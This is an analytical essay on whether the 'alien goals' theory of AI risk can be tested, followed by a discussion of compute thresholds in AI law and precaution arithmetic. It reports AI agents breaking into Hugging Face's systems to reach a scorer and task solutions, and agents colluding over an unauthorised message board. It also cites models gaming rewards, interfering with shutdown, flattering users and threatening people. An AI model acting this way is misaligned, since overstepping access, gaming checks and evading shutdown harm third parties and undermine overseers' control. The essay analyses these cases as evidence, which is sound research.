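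Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also argue that the everyday friendliness of AI counts against it and that the six cases show the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. These complaints don't fit together well, because a theory is falsifiable if observations can count against it. They may mean that the theory failed on its natural reading and that Yudkowsky and Soares then switched to a reading nobody can test. To show that, a critic needs the earlier prediction and its date, and the essay doesn't quote any such prediction.

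The cookie argument does expose a real danger in how Yudkowsky and Soares weigh evidence. They count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory and good behaviour as almost no evidence against it. This can be correct for a single observation, as it is for claims that "models can do X", but the evidence from clean results adds up, so it can't be ignored. If a safety test has a 20 per cent chance of finding serious misbehaviour when the theory is true and a 10 per cent chance when it is false, ten independent clean results would lower a credence in the theory from 0.5 to 0.24.

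The absence of AI plots to kill everyone is weaker evidence against the theory than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In a reply on the LessWrong forum defending the book, S.K. notes that no present model could take over or survive without people. An AI with alien goals would therefore gain nothing from such a plot today, so the absence of such plots is about equally likely whether the theory is true or false.

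### Predicting the end without the path

Defenders of the book often reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. We can predict that a beginner will lose to a strong chess program without predicting the program's moves, and that a lottery ticket almost certainly won't win without predicting the winning number. Likewise, they argue, someone might know that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones without knowing what the AI's goals will be.

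This answers part of the charge. The theory excludes at least one outcome, a superintelligence built by present methods that leaves people unharmed for decades, so if the theory were false, people would eventually find out. But people trust the prediction about chess because strong programs have beaten beginners many times, and the one about the lottery because every number is equally likely. The prediction about superintelligence has neither kind of support, because there is no record of past superintelligences and training does not choose among equally likely outcomes.

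Suppose a thousand possible goals would all lead to the friendly answers that developers reward, and only one of them is safe. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of the safe one is 1 in 1,000. If the safe goal is a thousand times likelier than each of the others, perhaps because it is simpler to learn, the chance is about one half. So the number of bad goals isn't enough to determine how likely training is to produce one, just as the rarity of systems that produce grammatical English wasn't enough to settle the hot mess dispute.

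Barnett and colleagues think training strongly favours the intended goal because it adjusts every parameter of a network directly, whereas evolution could select only genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its lifetime. They compare training to upbringing, since a person who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training can reach only surface behaviour, and that a model trained to talk like a sea captain doesn't become one. If a friendly AI and an AI that only acts friendly give identical answers throughout training, control over every parameter can't by itself favour one over the other.

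Nobody has measured which goals training favours, but researchers could test part of the disagreement on present models. They could show forecasters a new model's training data and the rule for rewarding it, but not the model itself, and ask them to predict its behaviour in fifty unfamiliar situations. Barnett and colleagues should expect accurate forecasts, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect poor ones. Accurate forecasts would undermine one of the main reasons for thinking that a superintelligence's goals are unpredictable, though they wouldn't prove that those goals are predictable.

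An investigation by Tim Hua, which S.K. cites, gives a hint of what such a test might find. In it, as of August 2025, Kimi K2 encouraged delusions less often than any other model tested. Its developer had trained it using tasks with checkable answers and self-criticism rather than training it to please users. The result therefore looks predictable from the training, but it concerns only one model, and the explanation came after the result.

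### Whether the rival must take the same risk

Anyone who says advanced AI will be safe is also making a forecast about systems nobody has built. Defenders of the book therefore ask what would refute the optimists. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the view that "it's easy to make AIs nice", which they attribute to AI companies, and argue that the six cases fit their own theory far better.

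Barnett and colleagues hold a more careful version of the optimistic view. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing successive versions and correcting the problems that appear. They point out that language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But a supporter of this view can regard any accident as one more problem to correct. The view would be easier to refute if its supporters predicted, for example, that the rate of serious unauthorised actions will fall with each generation of models, even when the tasks get harder.

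The demand for an alternative is fair, but it doesn't answer the charge that the alien-goals theory is unfalsifiable. Whether a theory is falsifiable in Popper's sense depends only on what that theory excludes, so a critic can ask what the alien-goals theory excludes without offering an alternative. If it excludes nothing, an equally vague rival doesn't make it falsifiable. But evidence supports a theory only relative to another, so anyone who claims that the six cases support the alien-goals theory, or count against it, has to say what the alternative is.

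### Testing a theory about a first event

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between AI that people can still correct and AI that they can't. Ideas about safety "can only be tested before the gap", but they have to work after it on the first try. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with landing a spacecraft on Mars. Before the craft enters the atmosphere, engineers can only test it in approximate conditions, and it may crash if they failed to anticipate something, as seems to have happened with the Mars Polar Lander.

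Researchers can examine parts of the alien-goals theory in present models, although nobody can test it on the event it predicts and then use the result to prevent that event. One part is that training gives models goals their developers didn't intend, and another is that the difference between the intended and actual goals shows more in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers similarly test a spacecraft's parachute and heat shield on Earth, and the physics they rely on has passed many other tests. If both parts of the theory turned out to be false, the prediction about superintelligence would lose most of its support, even though nobody had tested it directly.

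A further assumption is that there is a sharp gap between a helpless system and one that could take over the world. Barnett and colleagues point out that there are many degrees of power in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer anyone. They expect AI to pass through similar stages, which would give people time to notice problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons, which will kill their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow.

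The story assumes that the young dragons' behaviour gives no useful warning. If that were true of AI, we could learn nothing about superintelligence from the six cases either. Yudkowsky and Soares do think present models are worth studying, but they warn that a new kind of algorithm, or AI that modifies itself, could make the lessons obsolete. That is a good reason to give present evidence less weight, as long as they discount the bad behaviour as much as the good.

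### One set of cases, two theories

Barnett and colleagues say that all six cases are "distinctly human, not alien". Hitler was a real person, and people also cheat, flatter and threaten. They conclude that a "human drives" theory fits the cases better. S.K. replies that Grok adopted its persona after being told not to avoid well-supported but politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. also mentions a fixation on spirals in GPT-4o and some Claude models, which is hard to explain by any human motive.

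Part of the disagreement comes from the word "alien", which can mean either that developers didn't intend a drive or that the drive is unlike anything human. All six cases are good examples of the first sense, because no company wanted its chatbot to feed delusions, but poor examples of the second. The supplement lists better ones, including conversations between models that turn into gibberish and a Claude model that repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them.

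Neither side published probabilities before these cases came to light, so any numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that researchers pick a new model at random, put it in difficult and unfamiliar situations, and record the worst thing it does. The three theories might give these probabilities:

| Worst behaviour | AI is easy to make nice | Human drives | Alien drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing serious | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
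| Harmful, with a familiar human motive | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Harmful, with no familiar human motive | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The alien-drives column allows for plenty of human-looking misbehaviour because models learn from human writing. If a model cheats, the likelihood ratio favours alien drives over the view that AI is easy to make nice by 2.7 to 1, but it favours human drives over alien drives by 1.5 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be right that such a case supports the alien-drives theory, and Barnett and colleagues can be right that it counts against it, because they compare the theory with different rivals.

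With these numbers, six independent cases of human-looking misbehaviour would favour human drives over alien drives by about 11 to 1. Two inhuman cases would favour alien drives by 16 to 1, so all eight together would favour alien drives very slightly. The result depends heavily on how many cases of each type people collect, and both sides chose their examples to make a point. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that Claude appears so often in their list because Anthropic runs more of the relevant experiments than other companies do. To settle the question, researchers would need a representative sample of models and situations.

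They would also need raters to classify the behaviour without knowing which theory it might support. They could remove every mention of AI from the descriptions and ask the raters whether a person might plausibly have acted that way, and why. The raters should see the prompt as well as the behaviour, because S.K.'s objection about Grok depends on the prompt.

The alien-drives theory would escape any such test if a defender claimed that the pressure on companies to make their models seem normal removes nearly all visible strangeness. Yudkowsky and Soares say this pressure is immense, which is plausible, but they add that the weirdness keeps showing anyway. With the defender's claim added to the theory, the third column would become the same as the second. The likelihood ratio between human and alien drives would then be 1 whatever the models did, so no study of behaviour could support alien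 drives over human ones.

If AIs ended up with human drives, that wouldn't be very reassuring. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them. S.K. answers that making such an AI safe might be as hard as it would have been to stop the Germans from embracing Nazism. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* also distinguishes strange drives from dangerous ones. It describes the worry about inhuman drives as serious, but less alarming than Yudkowsky believes.

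### What counts as evidence of a motive

Both theories attribute drives to a model because of how it behaves. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on research into human-like failures of AI, argues that many such studies claim more than their evidence allows. It lists four things that can produce the same behaviour: a model may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, following a habit that training rewarded, such as "finish the task", or pursuing a goal of its own. To claim that a model has a goal of its own, a researcher has to rule out the other three.

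For example, one team reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. This looked like self-preservation, but two other researchers later found that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task. Interfering with a shutdown could be dangerous whatever the reason, but these results gave little support to the idea that the models wanted to survive.

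Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about a model's behaviour, the functional impact of that behaviour, and the mechanism inside the model that causes it. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. Counting how often a model lies supports a claim about behaviour, but a claim about the cause requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause.

Even the rate of misaligned answers is hard to measure. Gupta and colleagues examined *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data seems to make a model misbehave much more widely. They scored the same answers with different automatic judges and cutoffs, and the rate of misaligned answers varied from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 6 per cent after harmful fine-tuning may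 therefore reflect only the effect of unusual data.

They also cite *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers in both fields credited their subjects too readily with human traits, relied on anecdotes, and used words for mental states without good reason. In the most famous ape study, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim, then concluded from video recordings that Nim had largely been imitating his teachers. The comparison is as much a problem for a "human drives" theory of AI as for an "alien drives" theory, because a model that writes threats may be imitating a character from its training text.

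### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

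METR found strong evidence that the models considered their actions cheating, although an early article in Fortune (2026) had suggested they might not have. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. So misunderstood instructions are a poor explanation for most of what happened.

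METR looked for the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their answers, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 per cent by finding solutions or records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver. The difference may be small, since METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the transcripts and had no time to check the results carefully. Copies of that model had taken part in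 the attack, and METR noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

Both reports fit a habit of trying to finish the task by almost any means. The test had 898 problems, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. If the agents had simply wanted to break into things, one would expect a more even mixture of solved and unsolved problems, although agents with solvable problems may just have finished sooner. OpenAI also found that attempts at complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced them.

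However, some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which a habit of finishing one's own task doesn't explain. Supporters of human drives could call this loyalty, and supporters of alien drives could call it a new drive that nobody intended. OpenAI's less dramatic explanation is that the agents contacted each other because it had trained models to work together in other settings and the behaviour spread. Neither the book's supplement nor the Mechanize essay predicted that agents would make sacrifices for one another, so neither theory deserves credit for it.

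Before July, Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected AI under pressure to pursue unintended ends while recognising that its developers would object. Barnett and colleagues would have expected it to cheat, since they had listed among the most plausible future risks *reward hacking*, or earning a reward by unintended means. An attack of this kind fits both theories. If its probability by mid-2026 had been 0.2 under each, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the attack would not favour either theory.

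The view that AI is easy to make nice does worse. If its supporters had given the attack a probability of 0.05, the ratio would be 4 to 1 against their view. They could object that the main model was a research system, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later found in an evaluation that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This matters to users, but it doesn't show that training had given the model the drives its developers wanted.

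The incident also shows an ambiguity in the claim that "you do get what you train for", which Barnett and colleagues make and Yudkowsky and Soares deny. OpenAI wanted honest solutions, but its training sometimes rewarded cheating, and the agents cheated. OpenAI got the behaviour it had reinforced rather than the behaviour it had intended, so each side is right about one meaning of the phrase.

The evidence is also mixed on whether developers will have time to correct mistakes. The agents were capable enough to get around OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI could still stop them and change how it trains its models. This is the intermediate stage that Barnett and colleagues predicted. But an early warning did not reach people who could have acted on it. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, weeks before the attack, yet the leaders who handled a related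 security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or how significant such communication was.

People still disagree about how strange the agents' motives were. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. One reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's personal account, suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's own investigation of this attack covered neither question.

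Researchers could get closer to an answer by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one is never rewarded for cheating, and giving both a wide range of impossible tasks. If the copy never rewarded for cheating stopped and reported that it was stuck, the attack would look like a habit that developers can avoid teaching. If that copy kept finding new ways to overstep its limits, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would gain support over the view that behaviour follows closely from what developers reward. Researchers would have to use a different model from the one mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model and no longer lets even its own researchers use it.

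## Deciding before the test: training-compute thresholds and the weight of an untested theory

Governments often have to decide about a risk before researchers have tested the theory behind it. The European Union and California have both passed laws that place extra duties on companies that train AI models with more than a set amount of computation, called a *compute threshold*. The law covers a model above the threshold even if nobody has found it dangerous. One argument for such thresholds is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning as models grow, which is a version of the emergent-abilities account.

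### The case for counting operations

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of this argument. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper is about *frontier AI*, meaning very capable general-purpose models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

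They argued that such abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, that safeguards on a released model often fail, and that models spread quickly through copying and theft. A law that applied only to particular uses of AI, such as in policing or power stations, could therefore take effect too late. They wanted the rules to apply while a company was still developing the model.

Their evidence that abilities are unpredictable included the jumps that Wei and colleagues had plotted, but they also had reasons that do not depend on sudden jumps with scale. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, by fine-tuning it, asking it to reason step by step, or connecting it to tools such as a search engine.

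Anderljung and colleagues responded to the objection that many jumps come from the scoring rule. Like Wei, they replied that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about. They also pointed out that even if some smoother score would have predicted a jump, nobody may know beforehand which one to use. This second reply is more useful to regulators, who need a forecast before the ability exists. Even the later forecasts by Ruan and colleagues relied on benchmark scores from existing models.

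A company also needs to know before it starts training whether the rules will apply. Anderljung and colleagues found no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, so they listed several substitutes without firmly recommending any. The simplest was to cover every general-purpose model trained with more than, say, 10^26 FLOP. The amount of computation is an objective measure, and developers know it in advance because they plan it carefully. The threshold also exempts small companies, since a training run of that size would have cost around 100 million dollars or more at the time for computation alone.

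Another option was to cover only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. The rules would then apply to fewer models as regulators learnt more. But a model trained with less computation might be more capable than another if it used a better algorithm, so it could be hard to tell which new models the rules covered.

### The reasons legislators gave

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that figure. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

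Legislators wrote in *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, and that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. They called training computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, according to the state of the art when the Act came into force, and wanted regulators to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks. Using computation is also practical because developers allocate it before training and can therefore notify the authorities early, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 112*.

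California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators gave their reasons in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote of "concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They wanted the law to follow the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it, but acknowledged that those companies' models may also become dangerous and need further legislation.

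| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No minimum for the presumption | Most duties require revenue above $500 million a year |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate one individually | Outside the definition |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |

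According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines also let a developer dispute the EU's presumption by showing from a model's capabilities that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, despite the computation used to train it.

Legislators in the EU and California relied on the idea that more computation tends to bring more capability and that nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do. This is looser than the idea of a sudden jump in ability, which neither Recital 111 nor California's findings mention.

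### Hard to forecast is enough

People nevertheless argue about AI policy as if it depended on whether the jumps are real. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the paper by Wei and colleagues. The committee was referring to work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who had claimed much less. Even if every jump disappeared under a smoother score, that wouldn't mean anyone could forecast dangerous abilities.

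CSET illustrates the difference with an experiment by the RAND Corporation, in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. To predict when a model will start to help such teams, researchers would need a score that is easy to measure and improves smoothly long before the help becomes noticeable. CSET thinks one might exist but would be hard to devise. Schaeffer and colleagues found their smoother scores only after others had reported the jumps.

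So a compute threshold is justified only if two claims are true. The first is that dangerous abilities are hard to forecast for a particular model. If forecasts were reliable, regulators could apply the duties only to the models that needed them. The second is that models trained with more computation are much more likely to have such abilities. Both can be true, just as doctors know that heart attacks are more common in old age but can't say which patient will have one next year.

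The second claim has to be quite strong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new models are above the threshold and 10 per cent of those, or two models, are dangerous. If 1 per cent of the 980 smaller models are dangerous, that adds about ten, and the threshold catches only a sixth of the dangerous models. If one in 10,000 smaller models is dangerous, the threshold catches about 95 per cent. Anderljung and colleagues offer evidence that more computation is associated with broader and deeper abilities, but they had no dangerous models to count, because in 2023 they didn't think any existing general-purpose model was dangerous enough to qualify.

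Neither claim requires a phase transition. Even if dangerous abilities always grew gradually, larger models could still be more dangerous and forecasts poor. A real transition might even make a compute threshold look arbitrary, unless regulators knew where the transition was.

Suddenness matters more for deciding how often developers should test. If an ability takes a tenfold increase in computation to develop, a developer who tests after every doubling will see it partly formed about three times. If it develops within one doubling, the developer may see no sign of it until it is fully formed. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that safety standards could limit how much more computation each new model uses than the largest model known to be safe. This limit would be much more useful if abilities can develop over a small increase in computation.

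### What happens to a fixed number

Most published criticism of thresholds concerns the link between computation and capability. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that a fixed threshold corresponds less and less to the capability it was meant to capture. It estimates that algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months. If that rate held from July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP, to November 2026, developers could get the same capability with about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the computation. A model trained with that much computation would be above the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

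More models cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold as computation becomes cheaper and companies spend more on it. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). No known model had reached the threshold in 2023. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few had, but Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests many more will by 2027.

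A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient new models while it catches more and more ordinary ones. Lowering it to catch the efficient models would also catch more of the ordinary ones. Anderljung and colleagues predicted this loss of accuracy and suggested a threshold that falls automatically as newer models do better on benchmarks, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. Neither law adjusts its threshold automatically, but both require someone to review it.

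Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning make a model's abilities harder to forecast, which supports the original argument for early rules. But they also allow a model below the threshold to overtake an older one above it, which makes compute a poorer guide to danger. California's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's includes generating synthetic training data, but better prompts don't add to either total.

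This is a problem of construct validity, and the EU is better protected against it because the Commission can add a model or accept a developer's evidence against the presumption. California's rule is easier to apply. When the state reviews its definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both would be harder with a capability test.

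### Where the rules stood in November 2026

The European threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk uses, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

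The Commission has begun to use its powers. In late August it sent companies questions about their safety and security measures, and in October the news site Arab 48 reported that officials were reviewing answers from more than 30 companies (*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and a request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

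California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's definition also uses computation, according to Lawfare.

California may soon go further. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the governor ordered state agencies in September to recommend policies on compulsory independent checks, auditors based inside AI companies, emergency shutdown and wider reporting of incidents. The state published recommendations for new legislation on 18 November, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Moses expects the federal government, which has a task force that targets California's AI laws, to resist any binding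 safety standard.

### Four answers to missing evidence

Legislators who consider such measures face what *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Writers on AI policy have proposed at least four ways to deal with this.

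Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) would, with good reason, give no weight in policy to risk estimates that nobody has validated. We can check a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chance of rain against how often it rained on days with that forecast, but we have no such record for a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. If legislators accept such numbers, the most alarming advocate has the most influence. But a government that ignores the estimate still has to decide whether to take precautions. If it rejects a cheap one, it acts as if the risk were very small, which is also an unvalidated estimate.

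Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against demanding evidence that arrives only after harm. SB 53 shows how easily a law can do this. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds involve actual harm. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify under that heading. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, requires no harm.

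People can also use this warning as an excuse for not looking for evidence. Some evidence is unavailable before a disaster, but often nobody has looked for the evidence that is available. Anyone who invokes the warning should therefore say which parts of their account researchers could test now, since even the alien-goals argument has some testable parts.

Holden Karnofsky (2024) proposes that people commit in advance to act if a stated sign appears. The advantage is that they must say what their account predicts. SB 53 includes a mild version of this by requiring large developers to publish how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do about it. Developers choose their own signs, though, so a company could pick one that will appear too late. The method also fails if nobody is looking for the sign, or if the harm comes before it.

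The fourth proposal, from Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), is to choose policies that produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as such a law, under which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check their claims. Whether this works depends on what the companies disclose. The Reason Foundation fears that reporting will become a formality, and Moses complains that developers write most of the disclosures themselves.

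The law also doesn't require developers to publish how much computation they used to train a frontier model, which outsiders would need to know to test the theory that helped to justify the threshold. The report that developers have to publish with each new frontier model includes its release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of risk assessments.

### When a precaution pays for itself

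Some simple arithmetic helps to show when each of these proposals is the right one. Suppose that a measure costs 1 unit, in money or lost benefits, and averts a loss of 50 if an account is true. If the account is false, the measure achieves nothing. For someone with a credence of p in the account, the expected gain is

50p − 1

which is positive if p is above 0.02. The break-even credence is therefore 2 per cent, the cost divided by the loss averted.

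People can agree on the measure without agreeing on a credence. If their credences range from 5 to 20 per cent, the expected gain ranges from 1.5 to 9, so all of them should support it. If their credences range from 0.5 to 20 per cent, the expected result ranges from a loss of 0.75 to a gain of 9, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to adopt the measure. It would then help to find out why some people are below the break-even credence of 2 per cent. Arguing about whether 10 or 15 per cent is the better figure would waste time.

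The break-even point depends as much on the measure as on the account. A licensing system that cost 20 units and averted the same loss would be justified only by a credence above 40 per cent. A person with a credence of 10 per cent could therefore reasonably support a duty to report and oppose a licence. But people on both sides of these debates often talk as if believing in a risk committed someone to every measure against it.

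The figure of 50 is also correct only if the measure works perfectly. If a reporting rule averts only a tenth of the loss, the benefit falls to 5 and the break-even credence rises to 20 per cent. A credence range of 5 to 20 per cent would then count against the rule.

### What it is worth to test first

Suppose researchers could run a perfect test of the account before the government decides. With a credence of 10 per cent, acting at once has an expected gain of 4. If the government waits for the test, it adopts the measure only if the account is true, so it has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 49, which is worth 4.9. The test is therefore worth 0.9, which is the 90 per cent chance of saving the measure's cost of 1. The cost of the test and any loss from the delay must be subtracted from that.

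The delay is costly if the harm might happen before the test is finished. The last column of this table gives the highest chance of this, assuming the account is true, at which waiting is still at least as good as acting at once:

| Credence | Gain from acting at once | Gain from a perfect test first | Value of the test | Highest tolerable chance of harm during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% |
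| 5% | 1.5 | 2.45 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 10% | 4 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 20% | 9 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 8% |

A test is most valuable when the credence is close to break-even, because the result is then most likely to prevent a mistake. Below 2 per cent, where the government would do nothing without a test, the test's value falls again, to about 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 per cent.

Real tests make errors, which can leave them with no value for a decision. Suppose that a test detects the danger 80 per cent of the time if the account is true and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A reassuring result should then lower a credence of 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. That is still above 2 per cent, so the government would take the measure whatever the test showed, and the test is worth nothing for this decision. If the test detected the danger 95 per cent of the time, a reassuring result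 would lower the credence to about 0.6 per cent, and the test would be worth about 0.57.

This matters for AI because tests are generally better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. People who want to wait for more evidence should therefore say how often their test would miss the danger. If a theory is too vague for any result to count against it, a government can't find out whether it is right, however much it spends on tests.

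We can use the same numbers to work out when to wait for a warning sign, as Karnofsky proposes. Suppose there are no false alarms and, if the account is true, there is an 80 per cent chance of a clear sign in time to act. At a credence of 10 per cent, waiting has an expected gain of 3.92, slightly less than the 4 from acting at once. But if the measure costs 4 units instead of 1, the expected gain is 3.68 from waiting and only 1 from acting at once.

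So it makes sense to take light precautions early and to wait for a warning sign before imposing heavy ones. A duty to report would normally be a light precaution, and a ban on releasing a model a heavy one. Reporting may also make warning signs easier to notice, which is a good reason to support policies that produce evidence, even for someone who doubts that they will prevent much harm directly.

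### Invented numbers and forgotten rivals

The calculation is only as good as the credences people put into it, and a credence is easy to invent. When a precaution is a small burden and the possible loss is large, a single high number can decide the result. If the estimates range from 0.5 to 20 per cent, a legislator who put 90 per cent of the weight on the low figure and 10 per cent on the high one would arrive at 2.45 per cent and support the measure. The high figure would decide the policy even if someone had made it up.

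This problem is worse when the predicted loss is very large. If a theory predicts a loss of a million units, giving up 1 unit to prevent it breaks even at a credence of one in a million. Nobody has the evidence to judge whether an untested theory deserves a credence of one in a million or one in ten million, so anyone could justify almost any precaution by describing a terrible enough outcome. At that point, it is more sensible to treat the calculation as having no answer and ask what observation would move the credence into a range that people can estimate.

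A credence can also look reasonable because it leaves out part of the argument. For a threshold, p is the probability that every condition needed for the rule to avert the loss holds. Someone might give a 50 per cent chance that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning, a 40 per cent chance that, if they do, they will arrive in a model above the threshold, and a 25 per cent chance that the rule would then prevent the harm. Multiplying these gives a p of only 5 per cent. Most of the public argument is about the first number, although the other two each reduce p more.

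The calculation also goes wrong if it leaves out rival accounts. The worst outcome it has included so far is that the measure wastes 1 unit. But Anderljung and colleagues list several ways regulation could backfire. Companies might move to places with weaker rules, power might concentrate in a few licensed developers, and governments might abuse their control over AI.

Suppose that one such account predicts that the measure itself will cause a loss of 50, and that someone has a credence of q in it. The expected gain becomes

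50p − 50q − 1

and the measure pays only if p is more than 2 percentage points above q. With p at 10 per cent, a q of 8 per cent removes the whole gain. A person who thinks hard about p and never considers q may get the wrong answer with great precision. But q needs evidence as much as p does, because otherwise opponents could cancel any precaution by inventing a disaster that it might cause.

### The same demand on doing nothing

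Advice to do nothing usually rests on a qualitative theory too, such as that abilities will grow gradually enough for developers to notice and correct any danger, or that rules will drive away innovation. Both theories may be true, but they are no better tested than the ones they oppose. The claim about innovation is also as vague as one about a "phase transition" until someone says which companies will do less of what, and by when.

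In the example, a person who rejects the measure because the danger is unproven must be more than 98 per cent sure that the account is false. A lack of proof doesn't justify that much confidence. Opponents usually have better arguments. They can argue that the measure costs 5 units instead of 1, that it would avert little of the loss, or that it would cause harm of its own. Someone could check each of these claims after the law comes into force.

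Opponents can also fairly point out that laws are hard to remove. If a measure would stay in force for years after its supporters turned out to be wrong, its total burden is larger than that of the first year alone. Legislators could reduce this burden with an expiry date and a list of results that would justify renewal. California's yearly reviews are a weaker safeguard, because the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions.

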